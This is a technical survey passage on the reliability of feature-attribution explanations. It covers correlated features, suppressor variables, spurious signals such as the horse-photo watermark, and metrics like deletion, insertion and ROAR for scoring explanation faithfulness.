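Shuffling destroys the feature's relationship to every other column. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.45, and only 0.3% of real rows have a difference of more than three times that, compared with 34% of rows after a shuffle. The importance score therefore depends on the model's output in regions where the model had no training data. *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) describes this problem.

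Their subtitle adds that variable importance "requires at least one more model". This could be a second model trained without the feature, whose error is compared with the original's, or a model of the feature's distribution given the others, used to draw realistic replacements. Both options change what is measured, as well as the inputs. Suppose the target is x₁ itself, so that f = x₁ makes no errors. Shuffling x₁ raises the mean squared error to 2. A model retrained without x₁ can predict it as 0.9x₂, with an error of only 0.19. The 2 is the error this model would make with a scrambled x₁, while the 0.19 is how much a new model would lose without x₁. If x₂ were an exact copy of x₁, the retrained model's error would be 0, and the only feature that f uses would appear unimportant.

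### When retraining changes the ranking

Correlation can change the explanation of a single model, but it also allows training to produce different models that predict equally well. Suppose the target is the average of x₁ and x₂, again with a correlation of 0.9. The models 0.95x₁ and 0.95x₂ each explain 95% of the target's variation. A training procedure that keeps one feature from each correlated pair might keep either, depending on chance variations in the data or on a random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training). Marginal attributions would rank x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other.

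Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem. Their paper is a preprint by independent researchers. It concerns rankings of features by global importance and asks for three properties. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher attribution in that model. It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it decides the order of every pair. ("Faithful" here means only agreement with the attribution scores, which might themselves misdescribe the model, and "complete" has nothing to do with attributions summing to the output.)

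Suppose j has a higher score than k in one model and a lower score in a second. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say j. A stable ranking then puts j first for both models. But k has the higher score in the second model, so the ranking is not faithful to it. Therefore, no ranking can have all three properties.

The proof is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that training can produce two such models. Correlation alone does not guarantee this in practice. Rankings flip when features are both strongly correlated and similarly important. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a dataset of breast tumours. Two measurements of tumour size, with a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 48%, where 50% would mean that their order was random. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, had a flip rate of 2%. In a dataset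 of real loans, none of the three correlated pairs they tested was unstable, although one had a correlation of 0.86.

To find out how common this is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each and examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of its models disagreed with the majority about the order of any such pair. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

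A dataset counts toward the 68% if even one pair among hundreds is unstable. Caraker and colleagues consider the figure a conservative estimate, since a test with 20 models will often miss a pair whose true flip rate is only just 10%. But the test can also flag pairs whose true rate is below the threshold. They calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% exceeds the threshold 7.5% of the time. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they behaved independently, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of them exceeded it. This may explain part of the high figure for datasets with many features. The survey shows that unstable pairs are common, but it provides little evidence about how much of a typical ranking is unreliable.

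The paper's quantitative bounds are less well supported than its main theorem because they depend on assumed axioms, such as that a feature's attribution is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. From these axioms, Caraker and colleagues derive that the dominant feature of a correlated group gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the others, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9 this is 5.3. In their own tests, the ratio of split counts was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. They checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning, but this confirms only that the bounds follow from the axioms, not that real models satisfy them.

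Caraker and colleagues also argue that conditional Shapley values do not stop models from ranking two features in opposite orders when the features have equal causal effects and symmetrical places in the causal graph. This cannot be true of exact copies, which receive equal conditional values in every model. The argument may hold for imperfectly correlated features, but the experiment behind it used a software mode that, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge, does not exactly implement conditional values. The results are also inconsistent. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the features' effects, the flip rate is 48% in one table and zero in another.

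### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy is to give up completeness and allow ties between features. One trains many models with different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages these values across the models, a method Caraker and colleagues call DASH. If half of the models rely on x₁ and half on x₂, both features get about the same score. When the difference between two features' scores is small compared with its statistical uncertainty, one reports a tie.

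In one of their simulations, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate of correlated features to below 1%. In another, it fell from 16–19% for single models to 3–4%. The two measurements of tumour size still had a flip rate of 30% when each average covered 25 models. The paper reports that this rate dropped to zero at 50, but the study had only 50 models, so there was probably no second set of 50 to compare with the first. According to the paper's formula, this pair needs about 120 models.

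Attributions averaged over many models describe what a training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from what any single model does. In a simulation of loan decisions, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models on data with five correlated types of income and found that 43% of refused applicants got a different main reason depending on the model. They recommend averaging so that everyone receives the same stable reason. But if only one of those models made the decision, and it relied on salary and ignored bonuses, "salary" explains the refusal more accurately than "salary and bonus jointly". For debugging a model in use, Caraker and colleagues suggest showing that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

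The same distinction weakens its claim that auditing one model for discrimination amounts to tossing a coin. Two auditors who examine separately trained models may well reach opposite conclusions and may both be right, because the models can use different features. An auditor who examines the deployed model twice with the same data and method should get the same answer. Instability under retraining is a serious problem for anyone who uses a model's ranking to learn about the data, such as the biologist choosing genes to test. For someone who needs to understand one deployed model, it mainly means that a new explanation is needed when the model is retrained.

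### What the remedies can do

Some methods avoid dividing credit for shared information by scoring only each feature's unique information. Sengupta and colleagues take the information a feature gives about the model's output beyond what its most closely related features give, and divide it by the information that the feature and those neighbours give together. This keeps redundant features out of the top ranks, but it can also hide a feature that matters. The table shows the results for f = x₁ at x₁ = 1, when the dataset also contains an exact copy of x₁.

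| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| Unique information | 0 | 0 |
| One score for the group | 1 (shared) | 1 (shared) |

A reader who saw only the two zeros might conclude that the model ignores this measurement. Sengupta and colleagues report that their method showed its clearest advantage in tests with artificially added near-duplicates, and that comparisons on real data were mixed.

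Grouping correlated features and reporting one score for each group is the most dependable of these remedies. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the pair scores 1 under both value functions (1 + 0 and 0.55 + 0.45). If each group is independent of the others, marginal and conditional values for whole groups always agree. Group scores should also change less when the model is retrained, because switching from one feature to its near-copy leaves the total much the same. However, it is hard to decide where a group ends. Caraker and colleagues suggest a correlation of 0.5 as the threshold, but features correlated at 0.5 can still carry quite different information. In the malware data, even the standard groups of features depend on one another. An applicant also cannot learn from a group score which of the grouped features to change.

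Modelling the dependence can help if some of it is known exactly. In the loan example, RelShap uses a rule from the database, that age determines life stage, and allows only combinations of values that obey it. When a calculation fixes the age at 35, the life stage has to be "middle". Life stage was the most important feature under ordinary SHAP, with a score of 0.23. Under RelShap its score fell to zero, and age became the most important feature. Lee and colleagues calculated both sets of values exactly, so sampling error cannot explain the change.

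This removes the impossible applicants, but the model can still use a column that RelShap scores at zero. A marginal Shapley value is always zero for a feature that the model never uses, so the earlier score of 0.23 proves that the output depends on the life-stage column for at least some of the combinations tried. RelShap scores the column at zero because it adds nothing once the age is known. An engineer who deleted the column because of that zero could break the model.

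Removing redundant features before training prevents credit from being divided among copies, but it produces a different model, which may be less accurate. Reporting ties takes less work and is more honest than ranking features in an order that the next training run may reverse, although establishing a tie requires training several models.

The value function is easy to state, and a Shapley value is hard to interpret without it. A report that gives x₂ a score of 0.45 should state whether the missing features came from the whole dataset or from similar cases, and name that dataset. Readers can then tell that the score may reflect a correlation rather than anything the model does. Changing x₂ alone can show whether the model uses it. To learn what would happen to a real applicant, it is better to also change the features that would change with x₂.

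## Can attributions tell causes from confounders and noise-cancelling features?

A model can depend on a feature that has no relationship to what it predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so the same reading can be ordinary in one patient and worrying in another, and a good model uses age to correct for this. Age is then a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the target that improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

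Haufe and colleagues reduce the problem to two features, with X₁ = Y − X₂. The target Y is 1 for patients who have the disease and −1 for those who don't, in equal numbers. X₂ is noise, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and independent of Y. X₁ is a measurement of the disease contaminated by this noise. The best model is f = X₁ + X₂, which cancels the noise and is always right. Diagnosing the disease from X₂ alone would be no better than chance.

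Suppose a patient has the disease (Y = 1) and X₂ = 2, so that X₁ = −1 and the output is 1.

| Method | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal Shapley value | −1 | 2 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Causal Shapley value | 0 | 1 |

Both features average 0 over the dataset, so the marginal Shapley value of each is its own value. For the conditional version, knowing only X₂ leaves the expected output at 0. Knowing only X₁ lowers it to −0.76, wrongly suggesting a healthy patient, because a reading of −1 is more common among healthy patients. X₂ therefore adds 0 if it enters first and 1.76 if it enters second, so its conditional Shapley value is the average, 0.88. Even causal Shapley values, calculated with the correct causal graph, give all the credit to X₂, which has nothing to do with the disease.

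Removing X₂ leads to the same conclusion. With X₂ fixed at 0, the output is Y − X₂, which has the right sign in 84% of cases instead of 100%. Shuffling X₂ among patients lowers the accuracy to 76%. Retraining without X₂ gives 84% again, the highest accuracy any classifier can reach with only X₁.

It is not obvious whether this model "uses" X₂. Haufe and colleagues point out that if X₂ changes in the world, X₁ changes by the opposite amount, so the output stays the same. But if someone changes only the X₂ value entered into the model, the output changes by just as much.

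### Which methods reject suppressors

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for what common methods return in a slightly more general case. X₁ is the target plus noise with standard deviation s₁, X₂ is pure noise with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises have correlation c. The best linear model gives X₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of X₁. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the weight of the suppressor, X₂, is 2.4 times as large in magnitude as that of the only informative feature, so looking only at the top-ranked features does not exclude suppressors.

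Most methods give the suppressor credit whenever c is not 0:

- The gradient returns the weights themselves, and LIME approximately recovers them. So does layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back layer by layer and divides it among the inputs.
- Integrated gradients also gives a score that is non-zero in general. The formula in the paper contains squared feature values, which does not follow from the method's definition, but this conclusion holds either way.
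- Marginal SHAP values are proportional to X₂. Conditional ones depend on X₁ as well.
- A counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision, changes X₂ along with X₁.
- Removing X₂ from the model raises the mean squared error by α²c²s₁², where α is the weight of X₁. Shuffling X₂ raises it by twice as much.

A few methods give the suppressor exactly zero. Pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which gives (1, 0) in the example X₁ = Y − X₂. M-plots show the model's average output among cases that share a value of one feature, and the plot is flat for a suppressor. FIRM (the feature importance ranking measure) calculates how much that average varies, so it returns zero. PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend Pattern to neural networks.

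Shapley values may or may not give X₂ credit, depending on how one computes v(S), the share of the target's variance that the features in S explain. If one divides the full model's share among its features, using each feature's correlation with the target, X₂ gets nothing and the scores are (1, 0). If one instead retrains a model for every subset of features, X₁ alone explains half of the variance and both features together explain all of it, so X₂ gets ¼.

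These results assume a linear model, normally distributed noise and a suppressor that is exactly independent of the target. The methods that reject suppressors also have weaknesses, because they examine each feature's relationship to the output separately. Suppose two independent features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability and the target is their product. Pattern scores both at zero because neither is correlated with the target, although together they determine it completely. Pattern also ignores noise-cancelling features that the model needs, and it can credit features that the model doesn't use. For example, if x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, Pattern gives x₂ a score of 0.9 even when the model uses only x₁.

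*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. An image's class affected the top left and bottom left patches. A random distractor, unrelated to the class, affected the top left and top right. Linear classifiers could use the top right patch to estimate the distractor and subtract it from the top left. The paper scored each explanation by the probability that it ranked a random class-related pixel above a random unrelated one, so guessing would score 0.5.

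When the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, while LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. Permutation importance and LRP gave much less importance to the bottom left patch, which contained only signal, than to the top right patch, which contained only the distractor.

This ranking follows largely from the scoring rule. In linear data like these, a pixel is related to the class exactly when the two covary, and Pattern measures that covariance. Wilming and colleagues observed that PatternNet's and PatternAttribution's explanations of a single image barely resembled that image. The top-ranked methods seem to have described the training data more than the individual predictions.

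### The call for formal definitions

Haufe and colleagues see suppressors as a symptom of a broader problem. Researchers usually begin with an algorithm and then demonstrate it on selected data, without stating what problem it solves. Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, introduced LIME without defining which features it should highlight. Yet they suggested that if LIME shows sneezing and headache supporting a diagnosis of flu, a doctor can decide whether to trust the prediction. This assumes that the highlighted features are related to the disease, which LIME does not guarantee.

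Haufe and colleagues turn the assumption into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it gives a significantly non-zero score is statistically dependent on the target. They regard it as necessary but not sufficient for the usual purposes of explanation: finding faults in models and data, making scientific discoveries, and choosing interventions. The problem also affects simple models, because the best linear model in the example gives X₂ a non-zero weight, which can be misread as a sign that X₂ is associated with the target.

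They want developers to work in a different order, first finding out what users need to know and translating it into a formal problem. Only then would developers design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers, leaving qualities such as robustness until last. They expect this to produce several definitions of a correct explanation. In hiring, for example, a regulator wants to know whether sex unduly affects decisions, while a developer may want a list of every feature in use in order to delete the others. A non-zero weight on sex is enough to put it on the developer's list, but it doesn't settle the regulator's question, because the model may be exploiting a link between sex and job performance or removing the effect of sex from another feature, such as a test score.

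One defense of the existing methods is that an explanation meant to be true to the model should credit X₂, because the output depends on it. The simulation paper by Wilming and colleagues itself separates the features that influence a model from those related to the target. In the two-feature example, both features influence the model, but only X₁ is related to the target.

People who maintain a model need the first set. Suppose the instrument that measures X₂ breaks and reports 0 for every patient. The model's accuracy drops to 84%, and an attribution with the statistical association property would not have shown that the model depended on that instrument. Haufe and colleagues therefore go too far when they require the property for finding faults in models. Their argument is much stronger for conclusions about the world, because a high score for X₂ is no reason to think that X₂ is related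 to the disease or that treating X₂ would help anyone.

The property is also easy to satisfy, since a method that scored every feature at zero would have it. More importantly, it does not exclude features that correlate with the target because of a confounder. Excluding them requires knowing how the data arose, which the model does not contain. The function X₁ + X₂ is the best model both when X₂ cancels noise and when X₁ and X₂ are two independent causes that add up to the target. A method that examines only the function and the input must return the same scores in both cases.

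### Asthma and pneumonia

A project in the mid-1990s studied whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate system produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

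*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

The rule correctly described both the model and the data, but its intended use made it dangerous. A hospital that relied on it to send asthma patients home would withdraw the care that had kept such patients alive. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana judges that a model with such patterns is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

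The dataset's 46 features did not include intensive care, so the data alone could not reveal the reason for the pattern. The researchers learned it by asking doctors at the next project meeting, according to the first-person account in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Intensive care is an unrecorded step between asthma and survival rather than a confounder, because asthma leads to the care. An attribution would look the same if intensive care were a confounder.

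The project team knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in a neural network, but rejected the networks because it could not tell what else they had learned. They might have learned a similar pattern for pregnant women, for example, who might also have received more aggressive care. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but in a single weight that could be changed by hand. Logistic regression ranked patients less well. On one dataset, the probability of ranking a patient who died above one who survived (the AUC) was 0.77 for logistic regression and 0.86 for the neural network.

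Caruana and colleagues later returned to data from the project, covering 14,199 patients, with a more flexible readable model that adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. It again associated asthma with lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they would investigate before editing the model.

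The asthma effect was easy to notice because it was the opposite of what any doctor would expect. If the missing treatment data had only exaggerated an effect in the expected direction, the curve would have looked plausible. Reading the model exposed the patterns that surprised people, but this case doesn't show how many unsurprising patterns were also wrong.

### The watermark on the horse photographs

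*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network classifier with an older type based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches. Both accurately recognised horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The horse and its rider stood out in the neural network's LRP heatmap, but the most important area in the Fisher vector model's heatmap was the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

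The photographs came from Flickr, where pictures of horses very often had a copyright watermark. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition had overlooked this for years. The confounder is presumably the source of the pictures, since some photographers both favoured horses and signed their work.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the heatmap's finding by editing images. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector model became much less confident, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These experiments show that the model depends on the tag, but calling this a mistake requires knowledge of horses. The same heatmaps showed that the model relied on wooden hurdles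 and other riding equipment, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* mentions that the model recognised trains by their rails, which are not part of a train either but are a sensible clue in most photographs.

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reproduced the watermark effect with an anomaly detector trained to separate images of horses from other images. The detector also gave high scores to bars, grids and fences. According to the paper, a model has no way to identify that a feature which helps during training will be undesirable in use.

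Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow and can miss faults in a model. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups of similar ones. For the Fisher vector model's horses it found four groups: horse and rider, riding equipment, a tag on an upright picture, and a tag on a wide one. SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder model. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand.

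### Signals that nobody suspects

Heatmaps succeeded with the watermark, but we can't learn from one success how often explanations miss such faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created the faults themselves in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a trained model as faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes switched its prediction to the chosen class more than 85% of the time. They counted a model as normal only if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

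They then measured how similar the resulting heatmaps were, on a scale where 1 means identical. They counted 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for tags on hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
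|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and normal models on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and a map marking only the tag | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that heatmaps can confirm a suspicion about a visible tag if the user tests images that contain the tag. All the methods did poorly on the blur. The third row shows false alarms, because the heatmaps partly marked the tag even when the model did not use it. For dogs, these scores rose to 0.73–0.81.

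Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that untagged images give the user no warning. This is consistent with the results for guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps hardly differed between the models. But the other methods' heatmaps did differ, since their similarity of 0.35–0.39 is weak by the paper's own standard. Interpreting this difference would require knowing how much heatmaps differ between two separately trained normal models.

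A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, tested how people interpret the explanations. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some were warned about possible spurious signals. The explanations included SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a property that the user names, and a method that lists the training images with the most influence on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

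| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the faulty models, though the explanations lowered the median rating of these models from 4 to 3. But participants who saw influential training images also gave the normal models only 3, which suggests that they doubted the models in general rather than detected the fault. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rated the faulty models below the midpoint, and TCAV can test for a tag only if someone thinks to name it.

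Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. In an artificial test, the similarity between heatmaps from faulty and normal models was 0.996 when the heatmaps were pure noise and 0.991 when they marked exactly the right area. Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model it explained was faulty. For each type of fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on simple computer-generated shapes, then tested the second classifier on explanations of 60 models it had not been trained on.

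Guessing would be right half the time. Given integrated gradients, the second classifier was right 72–83% of the time on one dataset and 99–100% on the other. It was right 68–89% of the time with influential training images and 57–74% with a method that extracts concepts. On the second dataset, it detected the fault from heatmaps at least 98% of the time even for images that lacked the spurious signal and came from unaffected classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

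Explanations can therefore contain evidence of a fault even when people cannot see it. However, the second classifier learned from 70 models with the same fault and 70 without it, so the fault was unknown only in a limited sense. A user who does not suspect a problem would not have such a set of models to train a classifier on.

The horse tag was easier to find because it was visible and common. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, someone who checks the heatmaps of ten random horse pictures has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tagged picture. If only one in a hundred had a tag, the chance would be about 10%. Examining the heatmaps of the whole dataset, as SpRAy does, removes this dependence on luck, but someone still has to recognise that a group of heatmaps shows a fault and confirm it by editing the images.

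## Can explanations be scored without knowing the correct one?

Most models come with no correct explanation to compare against, so researchers usually score an explanation by running the model on altered inputs. If the top-ranked features matter, removing them should change the output a lot, and keeping only those features should mostly preserve it. "Removing" a feature again means replacing it with a baseline.

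Let s(x) be the model's score for the output in question, such as the probability of the class it predicts, and let R be the set of features that an explanation selects. DeYoung and colleagues (2020) proposed two measures for explanations that select words from a text:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Lower sufficiency is better because it means the selected features alone nearly preserve the output, while higher comprehensiveness is better because it means the output falls when those features are removed.

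Deletion and insertion apply to a whole ranking of d features. A deletion curve tracks the output as one removes the features in order, starting with the most important. An insertion curve starts from an input made entirely of baseline values and tracks the output as one restores the features in the same order. The score is the area under the curve, or simply the sum of the outputs:

deletion = Σ s(x with the top i features removed), for i = 1 to d

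insertion = Σ s(x with only the top i features present), for i = 1 to d

A good ranking makes the output fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so low deletion and high insertion scores are better.

Infidelity tests the attributions themselves as predictions. One subtracts a random change I from the input and compares the resulting fall in output with the fall that the attributions φ predict:

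infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²].

### Three features, opposite rankings

Suppose a lender's model adds a term for income to the two savings accounts of the earlier example:

s = 0.6 min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 0.4x₃.

The applicant's input is (1, 1, 1), the output is 1, and removing a feature sets it to 0. One explanation selects only the first account, {x₁}, and another selects only income, {x₃}.

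With only x₁ kept, the output is 0.6, so the sufficiency of {x₁} is 0.4. Removing x₁ doesn't change the output, because the other account takes its place, so the comprehensiveness of {x₁} is 0. For {x₃}, sufficiency is 0.6 and comprehensiveness is 0.4. The first account (x₁) is therefore the better explanation by sufficiency, where lower is better, and income (x₃) is the better one by comprehensiveness, where higher is better.

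Deletion and insertion disagree in the same way. Since the two accounts are interchangeable, only three orders need checking.

| Order of importance | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 0.4, 0 | 1.4 | 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 2.2 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1.6 | 0.6, 1, 1 | 2.6 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 1.2 | 0.4, 1, 1 | 2.4 |

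The order x₁, x₃, x₂ has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. One account and the income are enough to restore the full output, but removing one account first leaves the output unchanged.

Infidelity can even rank the same two explanations differently depending on how many features each random change removes. The Shapley values are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and leave-one-out gives (0, 0, 0.4). If each change removes one feature, leave-one-out scores better, with an infidelity of 0 compared with 0.06 for the Shapley values. If each change removes two features, the Shapley values still have an infidelity of 0.06, but leave-one-out scores worse, at 0.12.

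Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed another example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, with a four-feature model and three explanations of one output. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each ranked a different explanation first. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) looked for such disagreement in practice using reliability tests from psychometrics, which checks, for instance, whether two questionnaires about anxiety rank people alike. According to Shanklin and colleagues' summary, they found that measures for heatmaps do not all capture the same notion of faithfulness.

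### The baseline can decide the winner

Even a single measure can rank explanations differently depending on what value replaces a removed feature. The linear model 2x₁ + x₂ outputs 7 at the input (3, 1). With a baseline of 0, removing x₁ first gives outputs of 1 and 0, while removing x₂ first gives 6 and 0. The deletion score is lower for the first order, so x₁ should come first. If the baseline is instead the dataset average, with x₁ at 3 and x₂ at 0, removing x₁ first gives 7 and 6, while removing x₂ first gives 6 and 6. The deletion score is then lower when x₂ comes first.

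Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that for linear models and a baseline of 0, the best deletion order sorts features by weight times value. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out all produce this order. Picard and colleagues also claim that if removing a feature instead means adding random noise between 0 and 1 to it, the best order is by weight alone, highest first, which is the gradient's ranking. This order is backwards, because the noise averages ½ and so raises the output most for features with large positive weights. Removing those features last gives the lowest deletion score. Changing the baseline does still change the best order, which is their main point.

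They then scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with 11 baselines that included noise, flat colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed greatly from one baseline to another. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but Picard and colleagues do not take this as a sign of quality. Insertion starts from the baseline alone, and 80% of its score accumulated while the images were still far from the training data, as measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. The insertion score therefore mostly reflects which pixels most quickly make the image resemble the training data. Deletion accumulated 80% of its score on images that were still fairly normal.

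Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a stable ranking. When Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 methods and 10 baselines, the ranking still depended on the baseline.

A good baseline should remove information while keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. None of the 11 baselines did both, and those that removed more information generally produced images less like the training images. Most were not neutral either, since the network still predicted a class with high confidence when given an image made only of the baseline.

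Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model can give a correct explanation a bad score. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an explanation correctly marks the snow. Deletion removes the snow, but the generative model puts it back because the rest of the image shows a dog in a winter landscape. The classifier's output hardly falls, so the explanation scores badly.

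For each network, Picard and colleagues instead compute a baseline image that brings the activations in the second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. By their two criteria, this was a better compromise than the existing baselines. Part of the advantage is built in, because they measure the removal of information by how far the network's raw class scores fall, and the network computes those scores directly from the second-to-last layer.

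### When a blank patch counts as evidence

Off-distribution inputs, which also distort marginal Shapley values, can push a model's outputs in a consistent direction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumor". Masking parts of the scan away from the tumour changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A removal test would count the masked parts as important evidence of a tumour.

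This effect is called missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs:

bias = Σ q(c) log[q(c)/p(c)],

where the sum runs over the classes c, and p and q are the shares of complete and masked inputs that the model assigns to c. If a network labels half of all complete scans "tumor" but only a tenth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37. A perfectly unbiased network would score 0. But the formula also counts legitimate changes, since masking sometimes hides the tumour itself, and "healthy" is then a reasonable answer.

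The proposed remedy, MCal, corrects the network's outputs without changing the network itself. It multiplies the raw class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each, choosing both so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete one. This needs far less computation than retraining and works for models that users can only query. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected model had better sufficiency scores.

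That result is weaker evidence than it seems. Sufficiency improves when the model keeps its original prediction on masked inputs, and MCal trains the outputs to do this. The score could therefore improve even if the explanations ranked the features no better than before. The improved explanations also describe the network and MCal's correction together, while the deployed system may use the network alone.

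### Removing features and retraining

When removing features lowers a model's accuracy, the cause may be lost information or just that the altered inputs differ from those the model was trained on. Hooker and colleagues (2019) raised this problem and proposed ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR removes the top-ranked features from both the training and test data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Blank patches are no longer unfamiliar to the new model because its training data contained them.

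The retrained model's accuracy measures how well the target can be predicted without the removed features, not which features the original model used. If the data contain an exact copy of a removed feature, the retrained model can use the copy and be just as accurate. An explanation that correctly names the removed feature then scores no better than one that names an irrelevant feature. With retraining, the test also still rewards explanations that name suppressor variables.

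When a model is retrained with the marked pixels removed, the pattern of missing pixels can also reveal the label. For example, an explanation method might mark the top left pixel of every cat picture and the bottom right pixel of every dog picture. After removal, a new model can tell cats from dogs perfectly by which corner is blank, so accuracy does not fall, whatever information the two pixels held.

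Rong and colleagues (2022) later proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which keeps the original model and replaces the removed inputs with noisy values. This avoids the computation of retraining and measures the behaviour of the model in use. The result again depends on how realistic the replacement values are.

### Searching for the highest score

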